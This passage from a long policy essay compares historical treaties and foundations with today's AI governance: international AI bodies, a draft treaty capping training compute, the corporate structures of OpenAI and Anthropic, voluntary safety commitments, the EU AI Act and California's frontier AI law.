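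An effect of 40 points after a century is still very large. Freitas-Groff attributes it to people losing interest in an issue after the vote, and found no sign that policies build up their own support. This counts against organised constituencies as a general explanation, though few referendums create millions of new voters as the suffrage amendment did. Inattention also fits some of the cases here better than any of the six explanations. Most voters never thought about the sterilisation laws, and the Colorado compact's errors caused little conflict while the reservoirs were full. Prohibition, by contrast, never dropped out of public attention. However, most of the evidence comes from American states, where there was no invasion and the same constitution stayed in force throughout, so it is a poor guide to how a treaty will fare in a world war.

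### Studies that look back for centuries

Economists have also looked for effects of much older events. They have asked whether German towns that attacked Jews in the Middle Ages were more violently antisemitic under the Nazis, and whether the slave trade still reduces trust in the parts of Africa it hit hardest. Many of these studies report very strong links.

Such links can arise by chance because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrated this in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" and a "modern" value from two unrelated random patterns that varied smoothly across the map. A standard statistical test should find a significant link in about 5% of such simulations, but without a correction for geography it found one in 38%. The uncorrected test greatly overstates the evidence because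 a cluster of similar towns is more like one observation than dozens.

Conley and Kelly then reanalysed a leading result from each of 30 published studies, correcting for broad regional trends and for the similarity of neighbours. Only four results remained significant at the 10% level, two of them also at the 5% level. If none of the effects were real, chance would produce an average of three and 1.5 respectively, so these counts are hardly better than chance. The effects may still be real, and Conley and Kelly stress that the data may be too weak to measure them.

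An earlier review, Sevilla's *Persistence* (2021), was more favourable. It rechecked seven studies and found moderate evidence of effects lasting for generations. But the average effect was much smaller in the studies designed to isolate causes, at 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difference in the past, compared with 0.28 for simple correlations. Sevilla couldn't tell whether such effects usually fade, hold steady or grow.

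Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that large effects on the distant future are rare. He notes that the areas of Japan and Vietnam that American bombers hit hardest were no poorer or less populated half a century later than areas they had largely spared. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their prewar populations by the mid-1950s. These cases show that even a terrible shock can have little lasting economic effect, but also that cities are durable. People rebuilt them in the same places, so whatever had made those places attractive must have survived the bombing.

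This is only indirect evidence about treaties and foundations. The slave traders weren't trying to reduce trust in the twenty-first century, and a study of accidental effects can't show how often deliberate efforts succeed. The study is more useful as a warning against overcounting cases. Organisations that faced the same governments in 1945 are no more independent of each other than neighbouring towns are, so treating each as a separate test exaggerates the evidence.

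### Do projects aimed at the distant future usually fail?

*The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, a September 2022 blog post by Cold Button Issues, argues that attempts to shape the distant future have a poor track record. Its main example is Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to grow over 200 years. Boston's fund reached about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, and most of the money went to a private college. The post calls this a rounding error beside Franklin's other achievements. It adds that even one more party while he was ambassador to France might have done more good, by strengthening the alliance.

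The post also counts communism as a failed attempt to help the distant future, and permanent foundations as a risky one, because they can end up acting against their founders' wishes. It makes an exception for religions, some of which have shaped people's values for millennia. It concludes that people who improved their descendants' lives were mostly trying to help their own generation and the next one or two.

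Franklin's bequest is a weaker example than it looks. It should be compared with what else £2,000 could have achieved in 1790, not with everything he did in his life. The two funds started with the same sum and the same terms, so the terms can't explain why Boston's ended up two and a half times as large as Philadelphia's. Franklin couldn't choose who would invest the money in 1850, and a difference in growth of less than half a percentage point a year is enough to produce that gap over 200 years.

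One reply to Cold Button Issues is that at least 90% of permanent foundations, and perhaps 99%, will achieve next to nothing, but a rare success could make up for all the failures. If one project in 100 returns 300 times its cost and the rest return nothing, the average project returns three times its cost. A short list of disappointments can't refute this view, because a list of 15 such projects would contain no success about 86% of the time. It would take about 300 projects to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

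But it also can't support the view that rare successes make up for the failures. Another commenter objected that investors in start-ups can point to companies that made up for the losses, whereas supporters of permanent foundations have no comparable success to show. Until they do, they can only hope that the view is right.

The same commenter who defended foundations guessed that people with more immediate aims produced over 99% of improvements but also accounted for over 99.9% of the effort. If the shares were 99% and 99.9%, projects aimed at the distant future would have produced 1% of the improvements with 0.1% of the effort, making them about ten times as effective as the average per unit of effort. The numbers are invented, but the commenter is right that results mean little unless we also know how much effort went into them.

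Other replies offered successes, including limits on nuclear testing and the constitutional abolition of American slavery, which Abraham Lincoln reportedly wanted partly for the sake of "unborn millions to come". But Cold Button Issues had meant only actions aimed mainly at far future generations, and these examples also helped people alive at the time. The result depends largely on the definition, since a broad one includes much of the history of reform and a narrow one leaves a few eccentric bequests and some revolutions.

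The strongest objection to the post is that nobody has drawn a representative sample of such projects. This weakens the claim that they usually fail and the lists of successes equally. A fair sample would have to start from records made at the time, such as every charitable bequest registered in one city in one decade, and trace what became of each one, including those now forgotten.

Even without such a sample, the post gives a good reason to doubt projects that demand large sacrifices now. Their founders need to be right about benefits that come much later, and the record of long forecasts gives little reason to think they will be. Thorstad notes that only a few studies have checked forecasts made even 20 to 30 years ahead, with mixed results, and he knows of none covering centuries outside narrow scientific fields. The sterilisation laws and the Soviet state both did terrible, immediate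 harm for the sake of later generations, and the benefits never came. The Rosenwald Fund's schools helped children as soon as they opened, so they would have been worthwhile even if Rosenwald had been wrong about everything that came after.

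## What the record suggests for AI agreements between states

Governments have set up several international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. None of them can stop a country or a company from building an AI system, so members give up little by joining. Most proposals that would make governments forgo AI systems they want have not been put into effect.

### What exists in December 2026

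In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals for three years. Although they assess evidence and don't tell governments what to do, the United States voted against their appointment. In its first findings, published on 1 July 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups had two days to discuss regulation, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

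Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes, which are government offices that test advanced AI systems, share methods and run joint tests, but the network can't block a release. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names by 2025. Britain's replaced it with "security", and the American one with "standards and innovation". This looks like early drift, though both still test AI systems.

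China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these bodies with its own founding treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Iran, Vietnam and three others signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). The United States has not signed.

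China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it and that WAICO is still preparing to become fully operational.

The oldest work on AI rules is by the IEC and ISO, the standards bodies with roots in the 1900s and 1920s, which have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its standards cover terminology and, since December 2023, how an organisation should manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they comply, but certification is voluntary.

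### Sorting coordination from restraint

| Arrangement or proposal | What members do | Type | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC standards | Use the same terms and procedures | Coordination | Likely to last, with revisions |
| UN scientific panel | Share an assessment of the evidence | Coordination | Useful, but easy to cut |
| Safety-institute network | Share test methods | Mostly coordination | The methods may outlast the network |
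| WAICO | Share technology and training | Coordination | Likely to exist, less likely to be active |
| No AI control of nuclear weapons | Leave the decision to people | Restraint, with little to gain by cheating | Could last without inspectors |
| Cap on AI training | Forgo more capable systems | Restraint, with much to gain by cheating | Fragile |

The panel resembles the scientific bureaus that lost their survival advantage when finance ministries ran short of money in the 1930s. Its reports cost little, but few voters would notice if they stopped.

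Debre and Dijkstra found that half of intergovernmental organisations last about 65 years or longer. If WAICO's risk of closing were the same every year, that would give it an 81% chance of surviving for 20 years. The true figure is probably lower, because organisations are most likely to close in their early decades. Gray's figures for economic organisations suggest that about 42% of those still in existence make no progress on their mandates. If the same share applies to WAICO, it has roughly a little under an even chance of being open and making progress on its mandate in 2046.

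WAICO's membership rule is a point in its favour. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. They found that the Western-led ones mostly admit countries with shared values or advanced capabilities, while China proposed to admit any sovereign state and focus on helping poorer countries use AI. Organizations with more open membership were more likely to survive the First World War, though their global scope may be the real reason.

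Guey and colleagues also gave WAICO one point out of five for its machinery, because nobody had settled its budget, voting rules or secretariat. The signed treaty has since given it a charter and a list of members. A large secretariat would probably improve its chances of lasting more than another dozen signatures, but China's willingness to keep paying for it will matter most.

### When a safety standard becomes restraint

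Safety standards don't fit this sorting well, because the testing they require takes staff and time, and a rival that skips the tests can release its system sooner. Whether a standard can sustain itself depends on what developers lose by ignoring it.

Suppose that selling an AI system worldwide is worth 10 to a developer, and a safety test costs 3, including the delay. Suppose also that countries making up a share *p* of the market refuse untested systems. A developer that skips the test saves 3 but loses 10*p*, so once *p* is above 30%, developers take the test out of self-interest, much as a workshop uses the common screw thread.

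But this assumes that the system passes. If it fails, the developer can still sell it in the other countries and earn 10 × (1 − *p*), or 7 when *p* is 30%. The standard therefore sustains itself for systems that would pass but does much less to keep dangerous ones off the market. A failed test keeps a system off sale only if nearly every market refuses it, and governments whose own companies fail the test will want an easier one.

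States should find it fairly easy to keep agreements on common terms, test formats and incident reports. A promise to withhold a system that fails its tests requires restraint, whatever the document is called, and needs enforcement, as the duty to answer an SOS did.

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is also a promise of restraint, and it is hard to check. But neither government has much to gain by secretly giving AI control of its arsenal, so the promise may hold for roughly the same reason that armies with little use for poison gas left it in storage.

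### A treaty that would cap AI training

The most detailed plan for strong restraint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty. It would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at all mental tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty and call their numbers best guesses.

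Developers create an AI model by training it, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers on specialised chips until the model performs well. The draft counts the arithmetic this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** governments ban the training.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed methods.
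- **Below 10²²:** no approval is needed.

Existing models can keep running, but further training of them stops at 10²³. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to register these chips and must update the register every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for inventories and for caps below what countries already have. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit.

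| | Naval treaty of 1922 | Draft AI treaty of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Tons of warship and width of guns | FLOP used in training, and chips |
| What happens to the existing stock | Navies scrap surplus ships | Old models and chips stay in use |
| How cheating is found | Notices, attachés and spies | Registers, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers |
| What the main cap misses | Cruisers and better designs | Better algorithms, which a research ban covers |
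| Leaving | Two years' notice, which ends it for everyone | A year's notice, and the country gives up its larger groups of chips |

### Finding hidden chips

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips from its size and electricity use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

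A small site could break the cap. By their calculation, 16 H100s running at a realistic speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, 1,000 of them would take about 12 days, so inspectors would have to find the chips before training started. The cap is set low to allow for this. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years to train it, and an employee might reveal the site in that time.

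Surprise inspections need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, which is a serious flaw. The League of Nations Council at least excluded the parties to the dispute when it judged Italy's attack on Ethiopia. The draft partly makes up for the veto power by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations, and a veto would itself arouse suspicion.

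### Algorithms as the new cruisers

AI developers could get around a cap on training with better algorithms, much as navies got around the battleship limits with cruisers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. After *n* years, a level that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ / 3^*n*

The training compute needed to match a model at today's banned limit falls to 10²² after about 4.2 years. A developer could then train an equally capable model in about a week on 16 chips, without needing approval. If warships had improved that quickly, a navy could have built a 350-ton boat as powerful as a 35,000-ton battleship within the treaty's first five years.

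The draft would ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This would close the gap that the naval powers left open in 1922, but inspectors can't count research, so governments would have to interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. But a better algorithm can fit on a memory stick, so it is far harder to detect than a cruiser built over the weight limit.

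The draft at least lets its technical director lower the caps immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower. A rule like that would have helped the Colorado River states. But either country could still block a lower cap that hurt it.

The treaty's prospects depend most on what governments believe about superintelligence. If both governments are convinced that building it would kill their own people, neither gains by cheating, and the agreement is close to a coordination standard. Scher and colleagues take this view and call the incentive to cheat illusory. If one government thinks it could control superintelligence, the possible gain from cheating is enormous. The rival might also have no chance to respond, and in the model of arms limits, the threat of a response deters both sides from cheating.

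Scher and colleagues would raise the penalty by allowing sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI sites. They cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Such threats are far less believable against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. For the same reason, a country strong enough to leave the treaty would probably keep its chips.

### The case against counting and capping

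Costlow's criticism of the naval treaties, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, also applies to such a cap. If arms treaties usually confirm what governments have already decided, governments would accept a cap on AI only when they had little wish to exceed it. The more trusting country would suffer when that changed.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in 2023 that global controls on AI are unrealistic because some governments would refuse to join and others would cheat. He also thinks the surveillance needed to enforce them would itself be dangerous. He prefers continual, informal cooperation between governments, companies and professional bodies.

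Researchers who study verification have mainly answered the objection that governments would cheat. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that countries could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues add that the supply of chips is easy to monitor, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print them. But Scher and colleagues also expect secure monitoring features inside chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, foreign inspectors would need on-site access and would see training code and data that governments may want to keep secret.

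These are good replies to Thierer, at least for large sites and for as long as dangerous AI needs many chips. But they don't answer Costlow, because verification can show a government that its rival is complying but can't make the rival want to continue. The naval limits ended when Japan gave notice, even though everyone knew how many battleships it had.

### One central body or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether the world should have one central organisation for AI. They found that a single body would have more political weight, spare governments the cost of attending many forums, and make it harder for governments to pick the forum with the weakest rules. But it could be slow and brittle, and it would have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but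 that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse. Guey and colleagues, summarising this work, also say that competing forums can experiment and adapt.

Since then the field has become more divided. Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as a second pole, organised around sovereignty and development, alongside the Western bodies concerned with rights and safety. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) want the UN at the centre instead, and attribute fragmentation partly to export controls. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also welcomed WAICO, and said at its launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

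Chesterman doubts that institutional design is the main problem. He reviews a later book by Maas, which finds some benefits in overlapping institutions. He objects that the book keeps explaining what "we" should do without showing why those with power would do it. He argues that major new institutions usually need a crisis, as the League of Nations needed the First World War, though he grants that governments acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. The earlier record supports his argument more for agreements that restrain states than for agreements that coordinate them, since engineers agreed on electrical terms in peacetime without a disaster to prompt them.

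The League's health reporting, court and labour organisation all outlived its Council, which suggests dividing most of the work of AI agreements among several bodies. Test methods and incident reports would be safer in organisations with their own budgets than in a body that also has to accuse the United States or China of cheating. A cap on training is the exception because it needs one agreed count of chips, so that inspectors can look for chips missing from every list.

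### Where the comparison with 1900–1940 breaks down

A new battleship took about four years to build, so navies could negotiate about ships that didn't yet exist. The AI treaty would have a review conference every three years. If the research ban failed and progress continued at the estimated rate, the same computing power could do 27 times as much within those three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

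The draft is already becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running partly because those of August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. AI agents now do a growing share of that research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed today would probably need to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. They had warned that use would be harder to monitor.

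The governments that signed the naval treaty owned the ships, but Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what advanced AI to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Governments overruled Marconi's company in 1906, and they still control markets, electricity and the supply of chips. But an AI treaty would not restrain the companies until each government had turned it into national law, and they have more money and expertise to resist than Marconi's company had.

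Battleships were useful only for war and prestige, so scrapping them saved money. The chips that train a dangerous model can also be used to translate documents or help design drugs, and banning the chips would block those uses too. The Geneva Protocol avoided a similar problem with chemicals by banning only their use in war, which soldiers soon notice. A ban on using AI for cyberattacks or weapons design would also allow ordinary uses, but victims might not discover a violation for months, or learn who was responsible.

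## What the record suggests for AI companies and national AI rules

National AI laws are new and still changing, so for now the limits on the leading AI developers come largely from their own founding documents and from promises they can withdraw. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both say they exist to benefit humanity. Unlike Carnegie's foundations, which are funded by endowments, they need tens of billions of dollars from customers and investors, who may have other goals.

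### OpenAI's nonprofit and its business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that rival. Donations couldn't pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

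The board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its main power once, on 17 November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* how the staff revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Nobody disputed the board's authority to fire him, but most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which would have left the board in control of a company with hardly any employees.

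In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. One was that directors must consider only the mission, not profits, when deciding safety and security questions. At first almost the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

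OpenAI has drifted from what its founders wrote in 2015, and it has drifted further than Carnegie's peace endowment did from its original purpose. It still aims to benefit humanity, but that aim is broad enough to cover almost anything the company might do, and it has dropped its specific promise to work without a need for financial return. OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that a charity living on donations would have had no influence over how anyone built advanced AI.

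### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the final arrangements. The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. One of the trust's five seats was vacant when the company filed its prospectus, so three of the four sitting trustees could fill it. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, and a single share owned jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1% of that vote.

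The founders' share was new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that it was meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. The current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

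| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | Carnegie's peace endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Its own board | The trustees | The trustees |
| What they control | All seats on the company's board | Four of seven board seats | The whole budget |
| Who else can intervene | Two attorneys general | Founders and employees together | A court or attorney general |
| Who pays for the work | Customers and investors | Customers and investors | The endowment's own capital |

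It is unclear who can change the trust's terms. Anthropic, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the trust an experiment and said that large enough majorities of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. Shortly before the share sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is well protected against outsiders who buy shares, but much less protected against the founders and employees, with whom the trustees are most likely to disagree.

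That may be deliberate and even sensible. Trustees who choose their own successors can go wrong too, and nobody could have corrected Carnegie's without going to court. But Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a good general governance board rather than a group of AI safety experts. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence comes mainly through the directors they pick.

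### What the money can do to a purpose

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Together with a private sale to seven technology companies, it expected to keep about $117 billion after costs. That is about 13% of the roughly $900 billion it has promised to spend over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Five of the seven private buyers already supply it with chips or computing capacity.

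The suppliers' new shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, but their contracts give them other influence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner points out that such rights don't show that any supplier has used them to press the company, but they do make delaying a product more expensive. Carnegie's trustees could stop a project they thought unwise and still pay the staff from the endowment, while Anthropic's directors would have to find the money to rent chips if they held back a model for six months.

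Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this yet. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

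Both companies have also set aside shares for public purposes. Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Julius Rosenwald took the same risk when he kept his fund entirely in one company's shares. The OpenAI Foundation has a further difficulty because the directors who are supposed to restrain the company also control a charity that gets richer when the company grows.

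### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company. Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what protection it will add if it finds them. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies meeting in Seoul promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

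Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause on its own. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said one-sided commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that, by October, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would slow down only if the industry did so together.

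This promise was weak because it was one-sided. If one of the two bakers who agreed to close on Sundays closed alone, he would lose money every week and give his rival no reason to follow. When Charles Evans Hughes named American battleships for scrapping in 1921, he named British and Japanese ones in the same speech, and the United States gave up nothing until the others had signed. One-sided promises can hold when keeping them takes little sacrifice. President Roosevelt kept his 1943 promise not to use gas first, but American forces were winning without it.

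Critics answer that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would require a sacrifice, so Anthropic withdrew it just as it began to matter. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed limits the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A company also has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its rivals are careless enough to excuse it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. At the stock market opening, chief executive Dario Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been in Anthropic's "DNA from the start", but critics told NPR that going public would test this (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

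I think the company was right that pausing alone would probably have achieved little, and the critics were right that if a company can't realistically keep a promise alone, the public shouldn't have relied on it in 2023 either. The policy did have one lasting effect, because other companies copied the idea of a written framework and lawmakers then made such frameworks compulsory.

### Six companies and a January deadline

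On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditors could start work a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

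A common deadline removes part of the problem that caused Anthropic's promise to fail. Each company pays for its checks at the same time as its rivals, much as shipowners all had to replace Morse code by 1999. Checks are also cheaper than pauses. But an audit only reveals a danger, and someone must still decide to hold the system back. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues in a piece about Anthropic's share sale that a mission needs mechanisms to support it. The accord supplies some of those mechanisms but doesn't specify who can enforce them.

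Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord could still become binding. The Kellogg–Briand Pact had no penalties either, and lawyers later built binding law on it, though it took a world war to turn the pact into the UN Charter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it stays voluntary, it may not outlast the president who made it. President Biden obtained safety promises from seven AI companies in July 2023, and President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

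Secrecy would make voluntary rules even weaker. Earlier in September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish a separate voluntary framework, under which the government reviews advanced AI systems (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). If outsiders can't read a rule, they can't tell when a company breaks it or when the government relaxes it. In terms of the model of arms limits, the time to detection is then effectively endless.

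### A number in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

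A fixed number invites comparison with the Colorado River Compact. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the estimate behind the draft AI treaty, then 28 months after the act came into force a model at the original level would take

10²⁵ / 3^(28/12) ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP

A developer could therefore build a model as capable as those the act was written to cover at about a thirteenth of the threshold. But the act defines the relevant abilities as those that match the most advanced models, which keep improving, so by that definition 10²⁵ may be too low. Whether the threshold should go down or up depends on whether the danger lies in what a model can do or in how far ahead of other models it is.

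The negotiators of 1922 made their figures almost impossible to change, whereas the EU's lawmakers expected theirs to go out of date. The Commission can amend the threshold by itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. It can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not. The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years but renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. The BBC's charter, by contrast, ends if ministers do nothing.

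Other parts of the act have already been delayed. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps to choose job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the governments agreed on December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Business groups had lobbied for more time, and civil rights groups saw the delay as a concession to them. The missing standards and the lobbying may both explain the delay, because companies can't follow standards that don't exist, and those that help to write the standards have little reason to hurry.

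### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework, but must publish any significant change and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger.

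The law would not have forced a developer to keep a promise to pause, because a developer may openly rewrite its framework. The law prohibits only undisclosed departures from it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on Mowshowitz's revenue figure of $16.8 billion. Bad publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

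From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. This ensures regular review, but only the legislature can make changes. A larger threat to the law is a federal override, which would end California's rules however well the state had designed them. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*), but Congress had not enacted it by July 2026.

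### When is it worth making a rule hard to change?

Pressure on a safety rule is greatest when the rule starts to cost somebody money. AI companies can then afford lobbyists, while the people the rule protects may not know they need it. This is the best argument for entrenching such rules, because a government that can easily correct a rule can also easily abandon it, just as Anthropic abandoned its pause.

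The argument against entrenching AI rules is that nobody yet knows the right ones. The river compact locked in mistaken figures for a century, and AI changes much faster than a river. Entrenchment also protected Prohibition for only about a year once a majority of the House wanted repeal. It can therefore preserve an error because a few people benefit from it, even though it may not save a rule that most people dislike.

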